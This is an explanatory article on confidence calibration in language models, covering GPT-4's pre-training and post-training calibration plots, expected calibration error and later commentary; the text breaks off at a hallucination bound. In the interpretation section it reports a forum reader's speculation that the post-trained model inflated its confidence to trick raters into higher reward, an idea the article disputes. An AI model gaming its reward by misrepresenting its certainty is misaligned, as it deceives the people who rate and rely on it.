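# The GPT-4 calibration plot and the evidence that post-training degrades confidence calibration

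## How calibration is measured in a language model

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecasts come true. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain and on about 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance. The same standard applies to language models because they work by assigning probabilities. A model that gives 90 percent probability to answers that are right only 70 percent of the time is overconfident, and anyone who uses its probabilities to decide which answers to check will check too few.

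Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a calibration plot for each phase, and calibration was much worse after post-training. The answer to whether post-training generally worsens calibration depends a good deal on which probabilities researchers take from a model and how they score them.

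### Where the probabilities come from

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write the probability of token *y* after text *x* as

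$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

where *L* is the logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after a multiple-choice question the logits are 2 for the token A, 4 for B, and 1 each for C and D, with every other token too low to matter. The exponentials are about 7.4, 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so B gets 54.6 out of 67.4, or 81 percent. This answer-token probability serves as the model's confidence in B. Its logarithm is the logprob.

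Labelling answer options with letters makes a model's confidence easier to measure. If a model has to write out "George Washington", it spreads its probability over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other wording of the same answer, so no single probability measures its confidence in that answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt showed the options with letters, so that one token stood for each answer. A small change to the format, replacing the last option with "none of the above", lowered both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model in the study picked that option too rarely.

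Most of the questions in this literature come from MMLU, a test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free online sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and later models have scored far higher. MMLU matters here mainly because the GPT-4 plots and several later experiments used it.

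Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompting. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, continues with up to five solved examples, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The researchers took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it is the solved examples that make a single letter the likely continuation. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could be 24 percentage points away from its accuracy without examples, and up to 14 points away with them.

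Chat models need a slightly different procedure because they may write a sentence where a base model would write a letter. Plaut and colleagues asked for only the letter, searched the response for the first answer letter and recorded the probability of that token. If they found neither a letter nor the text of an option, they marked the answer wrong and set its confidence to zero.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

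*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition of calibration that most later work on language models uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every *p* between 0 and 1, the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*. For example, about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right.

Researchers estimate calibration by sorting a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. They use bins because confidence varies continuously and a test has finitely many questions, which makes an exact check impossible. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

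Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6.

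| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.06, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the upper bin. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so 60 underconfident answers at 0.7 with 48 right would have given the same value.

A reliability diagram usually omits how many answers are in each bin, and *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) warns that it can mislead when some bins hold only a handful. ECE depends on how answers are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues and Plaut and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each. Errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall in the same bin. Researchers also choose which probabilities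 to count. Kadavath and colleagues draw their charts from the probabilities of all the options but compute ECE only from the model's top choice. On a four-option question, the top choice always has at least 25 percent of the probability shared among the letters, so a chart of top choices has no points below 25 percent, whereas a chart of all options has many. ECEs from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

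### Calibration is not accuracy

A model that knows nothing can still be well calibrated. If it gives each letter 25 percent on every four-option question and picks one at random, it will be right a quarter of the time, as its confidence implies, and its ECE will be zero apart from sampling noise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language in general, noting that a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible string passes the paper's basic calibration test without having learned anything.

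Two other measures capture information that ECE misses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

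The model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.62, counting ties as half, so its confidence only modestly helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can also separate the two perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model that gives 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its accuracy is 100% at 0.9 and 0% at 0.8, where good calibration would require about 90% and 80%.

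The Brier score mixes the two properties. The model in the table scores 0.198, slightly worse than the ignorant guesser's 0.1875, because the guesser is wrong so often that low confidence earns it a good score. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect with small models on programming problems, where nearly every attempt failed and a good Brier score was trivial to obtain. Comparing Brier scores between models of very different accuracy is therefore risky.

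### Three things called confidence

The GPT-4 plots use the probability the model assigns to the answer token as its confidence. Two other quantities are also called confidence, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

Stated confidence is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes in its answer. Kadavath and colleagues tried training models to reply to the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A model can write "70%" after giving its chosen letter a probability of 0.99, because nothing in how it generates text forces the two to agree. Stated confidence is what ordinary chatbot users see.

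Semantic confidence measures how often a model's free-text replies to a question agree in meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the example "What is the capital of France?", to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. They sample many replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a second language model reduces each reply to a short standard answer. If seven replies out of ten mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 0.7. If the model is well calibrated, its most common answer should be right for 70 percent of the questions on which its semantic confidence is 0.7.

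When the model replies with a single letter, semantic confidence and answer-token probability are the same, because sampling the letter many times recovers its probability. The two can differ when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning that precedes it, and may be close to 1 even if the model would have reached a different letter on a second attempt.

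### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The resulting base model does little besides continue text, so it may well follow a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany, as Lambert (2025) illustrates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

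Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the model trains on example prompts with good responses and learns to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Some later recipes use around a million.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the loss with a reward learned from human preferences. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes these changes in limited steps.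 They trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on 31,000. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values. A coefficient sets the strength of this penalty and therefore how far RLHF can change the original distribution.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of human comparisons but without a reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

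Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when its output passes an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Lambert describes the open model Tülu 3 as using a small amount of RLVR, on about 10,000 prompts, after SFT and preference training, while large-scale RLVR was central to training the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. By 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Comparing a base model with its released version therefore measures the combined effect of all the training stages in between.

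### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect decent calibration from a base model. Suppose that in situations of a certain kind a particular token comes next a fraction *q* of the time, and the model gives it probability *p*. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the expected log loss is

$$\ell(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its derivative is

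$$\ell'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the minimum. The upper bin of the table gives a feel for the sizes involved. Those answers were right 80 percent of the time. With natural logarithms, a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.545 per answer on average, 0.7 costs 0.526, and 0.8 costs 0.500.

Training on log loss penalizes a model for both overconfidence and underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that extensive pretraining should already have found any simple adjustment that lowers the loss. For example, if a model is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent, giving its top answer a lower probability in those cases would reduce the loss. The model can make this adjustment even when it can't identify the right answers, as long as it has learned how often it is right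 in each kind of case.

This makes calibration plausible but does not guarantee it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that even logistic regression, a very simple model that minimises log loss directly, can be badly miscalibrated when it is not flexible enough to make the adjustment that would correct its predictions. Large neural networks have that flexibility but can be miscalibrated for another reason. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident despite training on log loss. Once those networks fit nearly all their training examples, the easiest way to reduce the loss further was to become more confident, and their accuracy on new images did not match that confidence. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that current models mostly avoid this problem because they train on so much data that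 they perform nearly as well on new text as on the training set.

The log-loss argument applies to the text a model trained on, whereas a calibration plot uses exam questions. A model could therefore be calibrated on average over the web and still be miscalibrated on professional law. GPT-3, a base model, had calibration errors of up to 24 points. Kadavath and colleagues later found that calibration improved as models grew, which suggests that the problem shrinks with scale. The argument does not extend to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which optimise something other than the log loss of the next token in a body of text.

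## What the GPT-4 plot shows and what it leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers calibration in two sentences and a pair of plots near the end of the Limitations section. OpenAI first warns that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and may not double-check its work when a mistake is likely. It then reports that the pretrained model is highly calibrated and that calibration is lower after post-training. The appendices give some detail on exam prompts, scoring and contamination, but no method for the calibration plots.

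### The two plots

OpenAI's Figure 8 shows two plots side by side with the same axes. The horizontal axis, P(answer), is the probability the model gave to an answer option, and the vertical axis, P(correct), is the share of options in each bin that were right. Both axes run from 0 to 1, with a dotted line along the diagonal. The left plot is titled "Calibration curve (model=pre-train)" and has an ECE of 0.007. The right plot is labeled "model=ppo" and has an ECE of 0.074. According to the caption, both models answered the same subset of MMLU, and the confidence values come from the logprobs of A, B, C and D, so the plots don't cover stated confidence or free-text answers.

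The average gap in the left-hand plot is only 0.7 of a percentage point, so the curve can't be far from the diagonal in any bin that holds many options. The average gap in the right-hand plot is 7.4 points. OpenAI gave no figures for individual bins and didn't use the word "overconfident", though readers have generally taken the right-hand plot to show overconfidence.

An overconfident model's probabilities are too extreme at both ends. Options with a high probability are right less often than they should be, and options with a low probability are right more often. On a chart like this, the curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal, starting above it on the left and ending below it on the right. The ECE alone can't confirm this shape, since underconfidence raises it just as much.

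OpenAI's descriptions of the drop in calibration differ a little. In the main text of the report, OpenAI wrote that calibration falls "after the post-training process", which gives only the order of events. In its launch post for GPT-4, it wrote that "through our current post-training process, the calibration is reduced". "Through" makes the process the cause, and "current" leaves open the possibility that a different process would do better. The caption states more bluntly that post-training hurts calibration "significantly". OpenAI reported no statistical test, so the word presumably just means "a lot".

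None of these passages attributes the loss of calibration to RLHF or PPO in particular. PPO appears only in the title of the right-hand plot. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and, later, Kalai and colleagues reprinted the plots with captions that described them as before and after reinforcement learning, a narrower description than OpenAI's.

Some writers cite the wrong document for the finding. Calibration Ledger, a website that records calibration results, places the plot in section 3.2 of the system card, the document in which OpenAI described GPT-4's risks and safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* has no section 3.2 and no calibration plot. Its main text mentions calibration only in a closing list of topics that need more research. The two documents are easy to confuse because OpenAI appended the system card to the technical report, and the card has its own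 Figure 8, which shows scores on a truthfulness test.

In the system card, OpenAI observed that GPT-4 tends to hedge in its replies, that it doesn't always admit its limitations accurately, and that its cautious tone may lead users to trust it too much. These remarks are about the wording of GPT-4's replies, not its answer-token probabilities, so they neither support nor contradict the plots.

### Counting every option

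According to the caption, OpenAI binned the model's confidence in each of the four answer options, so every question contributes four points to the chart. The two ECE values therefore give the three options the model rejected as much weight as the one it chose.

Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 95 percent on every question and is right 86 percent of the time. For the chosen letters, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 9 percentage points. The other three letters share the remaining 5 percent, or about 1.7 percent each on average. One of those three is correct on 14 percent of questions, so each is correct about 4.7 percent of the time on average.

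| Options | Share of all options | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen letter | 1/4 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.090 | 0.0225 |
| Other three letters | 3/4 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.0225 |

The ECE over all options is 0.045, half the gap on chosen answers. The same halving occurs for any four-option test if the probabilities of the letters add up to 1 and the model's only fault is putting too much probability on its first choice. With *c* for the average confidence in the chosen letter and *a* for accuracy,

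$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{4}(c-a) + \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{1-a}{3} - \frac{1-c}{3}\right) = \frac{c-a}{2}$$

Any excess probability on the chosen letter has to come from the other three, so overestimates and underestimates are equal in total. An ECE of 0.074 would then consist of 0.037 from each.

If OpenAI computed its ECE over all options, as the caption suggests, 0.074 implies that the post-trained model's confidence in its chosen answers was about 15 percentage points too high on average. If OpenAI used only the chosen answers, it was about 7 points too high. That difference matters to a user deciding which answers to check. For the pretrained model, the method hardly matters because the gap is at most about 1.4 points.

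Because confidence can't go above 1, the formula also limits the all-options ECE that this kind of overconfidence can produce to (1 − *a*)/2. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 86.4 percent on MMLU. If a model with that accuracy gave its chosen letter a probability of 1 on every question, its confidence in those letters would be 0.136 too high on average. Its ECE would be 0.068, which is below the 0.074 printed on the right-hand plot. OpenAI did not publish this calculation, but it follows from the reported accuracy and the caption's description of the bins. Using the lower score of 85.5 percent that OpenAI gave for English in its multilingual version of MMLU raises the limit only to 0.0725.

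At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. There are several candidates:

- The subset may have been harder than MMLU as a whole. To reach 0.074, accuracy would have to be 85.2 percent or lower even for a model that was certain of everything. With a more ordinary average confidence of 0.95, accuracy would have to be about 80 percent.
- The post-trained model may have been less accurate than the pretrained one. The 86.4 percent belongs to the base model, and OpenAI published no MMLU score specifically for the model labelled "ppo".
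- OpenAI may have drawn the chart from all four options but calculated the ECE from the top choice alone. Kadavath and colleagues had done exactly this at Anthropic the year before. At 86.4 percent accuracy, an ECE of 0.074 would then imply an average confidence of about 94 percent, which is unremarkable.
- The four probabilities may not have added up to 1. A chat model can give some probability to opening its reply with a word such as "The", and the caption doesn't mention any rescaling of the letters to make up for this.
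- The errors may not all have been overconfidence. A model that is too sure on some questions and not sure enough on others can exceed the ceiling.

OpenAI published nothing that settles which of these it was. The third assumes the least unusual behaviour from the model, but it assumes that the printed number measures something different from the chart it appears on.

The contrast between the two plots still holds. OpenAI presumably computed both numbers the same way, and the second is much larger on either reading. But the 0.074 is a poor basis for comparison with ECEs from other papers, because most of those count only the model's top choice.

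### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI wrote that the technical report would give no further details on model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. That list covers some of the information missing from the plots, but not the details of the test itself, most of which are also missing.

The caption doesn't specify which MMLU questions were used or how many. The full benchmark has about 14,000 questions, according to OpenAI's launch post, and a subset could be a random sample or a handful of subjects. The choice matters because calibration can differ between subjects and harder questions would leave more room for overconfidence.

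The pretrained model's low ECE roughly indicates the size of the subset. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. With ten bins and a model about as accurate as GPT-4, chance alone would produce an all-options ECE of roughly 0.007 on 1,000 questions and more than 0.02 on 100 questions. The subset therefore probably contained at least several hundred questions, although this estimate depends on the number of bins, which OpenAI also didn't report.

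The plot has no error bars, but the increase in calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training is too large to be sampling noise on any plausible number of questions. The tenfold ratio between the two values is less meaningful, because the pretrained value is so close to the noise level that a different sample could easily have halved or doubled it.

The plots don't show how many options fall in each bin. Three quarters of the options on an all-options chart are letters the model did not choose, and an accurate model gives most of those a probability near 0. Most of the chosen letters have a probability near 1. The middle of the chart, where a departure from the diagonal is easiest to see, may therefore hold few options. Zhu and colleagues warned about this problem with reliability diagrams, and it affects the right-hand plot more if post-training pushed probabilities towards the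 extremes.

The prompt used in the calibration test is unknown too. OpenAI gave the base model five solved examples for the headline MMLU score, and three for the multilingual version because some languages take up many more tokens. The multilingual prompt had much the same format as the original MMLU prompt, with an opening line about a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI model. The calibration test may have used one of these prompts, but the caption doesn't identify the prompt or show whether both models got the same one. Hendrycks and colleagues had found with GPT-3 that solved examples could affect calibration considerably. If the pretrained model got five examples and the post-trained model got a bare question in chat format, some of the difference between the plots could come from the prompt.

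Contamination, meaning test questions that appeared in the training data, is a smaller worry. A model that has memorised an answer can be both confident and right, which would make it look better calibrated than it is. From 1,000 randomly chosen examples, OpenAI estimated that about 0.6 percent of MMLU was in GPT-4's pretraining data. That is too little to explain the left-hand plot, unless the subset of MMLU used in the plot was very unrepresentative.

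The right-hand plot may not show the version of GPT-4 that the public started using on March 14, 2023. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent the following months revising it. The system card distinguishes an early version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, from the launch version, which had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. For the exams in the technical report, OpenAI used a snapshot from March 1, 2023 for most multiple-choice questions, one from February 23 for written answers and one from December 16, 2022 for a biology olympiad. It gave no date for the model in the plot, which is labelled "ppo".

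Most importantly, the plot leaves out which training stage caused the change. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in much the same sequence as InstructGPT, with supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO against a reward model. On some prompts, GPT-4 itself provided a second reward by classifying replies against a written rubric, for instance to check whether a refusal was in the desired style.

At least two training stages therefore separate the left-hand plot from the right-hand one. A third plot, made after supervised fine-tuning and before PPO, would have shown how much each stage changed calibration. The label "ppo" identifies the last algorithm applied to the model but doesn't establish that PPO worsened calibration. There is reason to suspect PPO, since training for reward can concentrate probability on favoured answers, but the GPT-4 plots can't separate its effect from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

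### Exam scores and TruthfulQA

The same report includes evidence on whether post-training damaged GPT-4's knowledge as well as its calibration. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice sections of its exam collection on the base model, which averaged 73.7 percent, and on the model after RLHF, which averaged 74.0 percent.

Individual exam scores changed much more than the average did. Of the 28 exams compared, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. On exams for Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which US high-school students take, the chemistry score rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent, while the microeconomics score fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent. Many of the exams are short, and the microeconomics drop amounts to four questions out of 30. The score on the longest, a set of 1,080 medical questions, fell from 77.9 to 74.7 percent. The average gives each exam the same weight, and weighting by the number of questions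 turns the gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2, so the overall change is tiny either way.

In the launch post, OpenAI added that RLHF does not improve exam performance and degrades it "without active effort". OpenAI therefore had to work to keep the exam average flat, but the post doesn't explain how and mentions no similar effort for calibration.

The comparison with the plots is imperfect because OpenAI had the model write an explanation before giving a letter in the exams, whereas the plots use the probabilities of the letters. The exams also use different questions from MMLU. The accuracy of both models on the questions behind the plots would settle the matter, but OpenAI didn't publish it. If accuracy on that subset fell sharply while confidence stayed the same, calibration would have worsened for a different reason than most readers assume. The exam results make a large fall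 less likely but can't rule it out.

A model's confidence can change a lot without any change in its answers. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 4, 1 and 1, the second option has a probability of 81 percent. Doubling all four logits raises that to 98 percent, but the model still picks the same option. Doubling the logits on every question would leave accuracy unchanged and could make calibration much worse. GPT-4's exam average barely changed after post-training, which is consistent with a change of this general kind but doesn't prove that one took place.

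OpenAI found that GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA after RLHF. The test pairs questions with false answers that are statistically appealing, such as common sayings and popular misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better at it than GPT-3.5. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the post-trained model chose the answer that you can instead of the proverb. But given a description of an American guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor, it wrongly chose Presley instead of Perkins.

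The improvement is less surprising because OpenAI trained its reward models on ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as not factual, along with further human comparisons. It also had GPT-4 list the invented claims in its own replies and rewrite the replies without them, then used the resulting pairs as more training data for the reward models. With these measures, accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA rose from 30 percent, for an earlier version that the system card doesn't identify, to around 60 percent. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had got into the RLHF data, so some of the gain could come from exposure to the test.

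A model can be well calibrated on MMLU and still do poorly on TruthfulQA, where the questions are chosen because popular text is misleading. Pretraining does not particularly favour the true answers to such questions, since in ordinary text a question about teaching an old dog new tricks is often followed by the proverb that you can't. RLHF appears to have made GPT-4 more accurate on TruthfulQA while making its probabilities on MMLU less reliable. OpenAI published no calibration plot for TruthfulQA, so we don't know whether the post-trained model's confidence was any better on the questions where its accuracy had improved most.

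## How the plot was interpreted and how widely it was cited

OpenAI published the plots with almost no interpretation, and readers soon offered their own. In March 2023, one reader on the discussion forum LessWrong assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 for an answer and then asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Under this interpretation, the pretrained model gave accurate probabilities, and the post-trained model exaggerated them to trick people into giving it a higher reward. Another reader guessed that RLHF was inadvertently training the model to lie.

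### Saying yes and believing yes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, replied that the first reader had misunderstood the plot. He had no inside information, but he pointed out that "calibration" without further explanation almost always refers to probabilities read from the logits. The plot's caption mentions logprobs, which supports his reading. Christiano expected both versions of GPT-4 to be much less well calibrated if asked to state their confidence, with little difference between them. He also thought that it would be surprising if a model exaggerated its confidence to win reward, and that OpenAI's researchers would probably treat this as a significant problem.

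His own, more mundane explanation was that training a model to give the best answer should push nearly all the probability onto that answer, even if the evidence for it is no stronger than before. Suppose a model's best estimate is that A has an 80 percent chance of being right and B has 20 percent. If it always replies A, it is right 80 percent of the time. If it replies A 80 percent of the time and B the rest, it is right only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A user who wants an answer is therefore better off if the model always replies A or, better still, "probably A".

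Christiano argued that, for most agents, the probability of saying yes differs from the probability that yes is true. A student who is 70 percent sure of an exam answer still circles it, without claiming to be certain. A pretrained model is unusual because, with a suitable prompt, its probability of writing "yes" roughly matches the probability that "yes" is the correct answer, or at least the answer that would appear on the internet. After RLHF, a probability of 0.99 on an answer letter may only mean that the model has settled on that letter.

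Kadavath and colleagues had reported in 2022, before the GPT-4 plot appeared, that Anthropic's RLHF models looked very miscalibrated. They called this unsurprising because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

Taken literally, Christiano's account predicts a more extreme plot than the one OpenAI published. A model that always put all its probability on one letter would produce points only at 0 and 1, but the right-hand plot has points in between. Post-training seems to have moved GPT-4 only part of the way toward that extreme, although the middle bins may hold few answers.

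One reader accepted the distinction but found it odd that RLHF should separate the two probabilities on factual questions. The reader argued that if RLHF amounted to a proper scoring rule on yes-or-no questions, the probability of saying yes would match the probability that yes was true, given enough varied training. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss or the Brier score, gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their real probabilities. Christiano agreed that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule, because the learned reward doesn't make good quantitative trade-offs, but he thought this had nothing to do with the plot.

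Christiano and the reader disagreed less than it seemed. In the example above, if the model says A with probability *s*, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.6*s*. This is highest at *s* = 1, so the reward is not a proper scoring rule, which is why Christiano expected the probabilities to concentrate on one answer. They disagreed mainly about whether this concentration matters. The reader conceded that it might not if people could get better-calibrated probabilities by asking the model for them, but still thought it useful for training to keep the logits calibrated directly.

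### The uneven bins

Another reader thought Christiano's account made sense but didn't explain why calibration after RLHF was much better in the 10 to 40 percent bins than in the 60 to 90 percent bins. Nobody in the exchange answered this objection, but the four-option format can explain at least part of the difference. Suppose a calibrated model gives a question's options the probabilities in the second column below, and training then doubles all its logits.

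| Option | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 78% | +23 |
| B | 25% | 16% | −9 |
| C | 12% | 4% | −8 |
| D | 8% | 2% | −6 |

The first choice gains 23 points, and the other three share the loss. On a plot of all four options, this question would add a large error near 80 percent and three smaller ones at the lower end. With four options, multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 can leave an option's probability unchanged only if that probability is between 25 and 50 percent, or exactly 0 or 100 percent. The curve should therefore cross the diagonal somewhere between 25 and 50 percent, which helps keep the nearby bins accurate. OpenAI didn't publish the values for each bin, so we can't check whether this explains the whole difference.

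In *AI #4: Introducing GPT-4* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called the right-hand plot a great illustration of human miscalibration. He thought RLHF had replaced good calibration with the human tendency to sort chances into a few rough categories, such as "highly unlikely", "plausible", "50/50" and "probably". He noted that the curve levels off at around 35 percent, close to the 40 percent turning point he associated with bias in prediction markets.

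The arithmetic of four options would also produce a turning point near 35 percent, so the turning point is weak evidence for a human bias. The market comparison also doesn't match the curve. Mowshowitz expected a trader with GPT-4's errors to buy unlikely outcomes at too high a price and sell likely ones at too low a price. Such a trader is underconfident, because their probabilities are too close to the middle, whereas a curve that levels off indicates overconfidence.

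Mowshowitz also wrote that RLHF was "deliberately messing up calibration", but OpenAI reported only that calibration fell and gave no sign of having intended it. He predicted that RLHF would also strengthen other classic biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. One commenter predicted the opposite, and the plot provides no evidence for or against either prediction.

Mowshowitz's practical suggestion doesn't depend on the psychology. He proposed that the post-trained model write candidate answers and the pretrained model estimate how likely each was to be right, perhaps with colours to show users which claims to check. This fits Christiano's account, in which the pretrained model's probabilities are still estimates of correctness. Mowshowitz also asked whether Anthropic or another developer could check for the distortion in its own models, though Kadavath and colleagues had published their result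 eight months earlier.

### From letters to forecasts

The plots look like the charts that human forecasters use to check their own predictions, and some readers mistook them for such charts. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, first thought that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. He credited Christiano's comments and Mowshowitz's newsletter with clearing up the confusion. In Laird's example, someone asks a chatbot how likely it is that a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and it replies "90%". The model may have given that reply a probability of 80%. The forecast is then 90%, while 80% is the model's probability of writing that reply. The two are the same if the model has to answer true or false and the researcher takes its probability of "true" as the forecast.

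The same confusion surfaced in November 2023, after *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. GPT-4 had to write a probability for each event, and its probabilities were overconfident. Events it gave a 20 percent chance happened about 35 to 40 percent of the time, and events it gave an 80 percent chance happened about 60 to 75 percent of the time.

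A commenter wrote that chat models are poorly calibrated, whereas base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. When dynomight asked for citations, two others pointed to OpenAI's launch post and the page of the technical report that contains the plots. But those plots show the probabilities the model assigned to four answer letters, while the experiment measured stated confidence. The experiment also had no base model for comparison, so it couldn't show that post-training had caused the overconfidence.

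A commenter called Sune pointed out a gap in the argument that good next-token prediction should make a base model's stated probabilities calibrated. Such prediction might well produce a calibrated forecast if someone described a situation, had the model continue the story many times and counted the endings in which an event happened. But there is no similar reason to expect calibration when the model writes a number, because it learned from text containing people's stated probabilities, and imitating those perfectly would reproduce people's errors. Another commenter added that if people always rounded to the nearest 10 percent, a base model would learn to round too. Dynomight, who had at first found the link between prediction and calibration intuitive, was convinced. Someone else asked why the experiment hadn't used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have been much closer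 to what OpenAI plotted.

A blogger who wrote *Alignment is not free* (2025), a post about upgrades that make a model's confidence signals less useful, cited GPT-4's loss of calibration on the technology forum Hacker News and suggested that something similar might be happening in a newer model. He called this a hunch, and he wrongly credited the GPT-4 finding to the system card.

### Calibration and hallucination

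Two theoretical papers reprinted the plots with OpenAI's permission and connected them with hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements. Both argue that a calibrated model can't avoid hallucinating about some kinds of fact. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala wrote the first, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in 2023, when Kalai was at Microsoft Research. Kalai later moved to OpenAI, where he and two colleagues wrote the second with Vempala in 2025.

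The 2023 argument concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose half the lunches in the training data appear there exactly once. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about half the lunches in new text will be missing from the training data. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign about half its probability to such lunches. Nothing in the training data shows which of them took place, and nearly all the lunches one could invent did not, so roughly half the model's statements about lunches will be false.

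Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound that holds with at least 99 percent probability over possible sets of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

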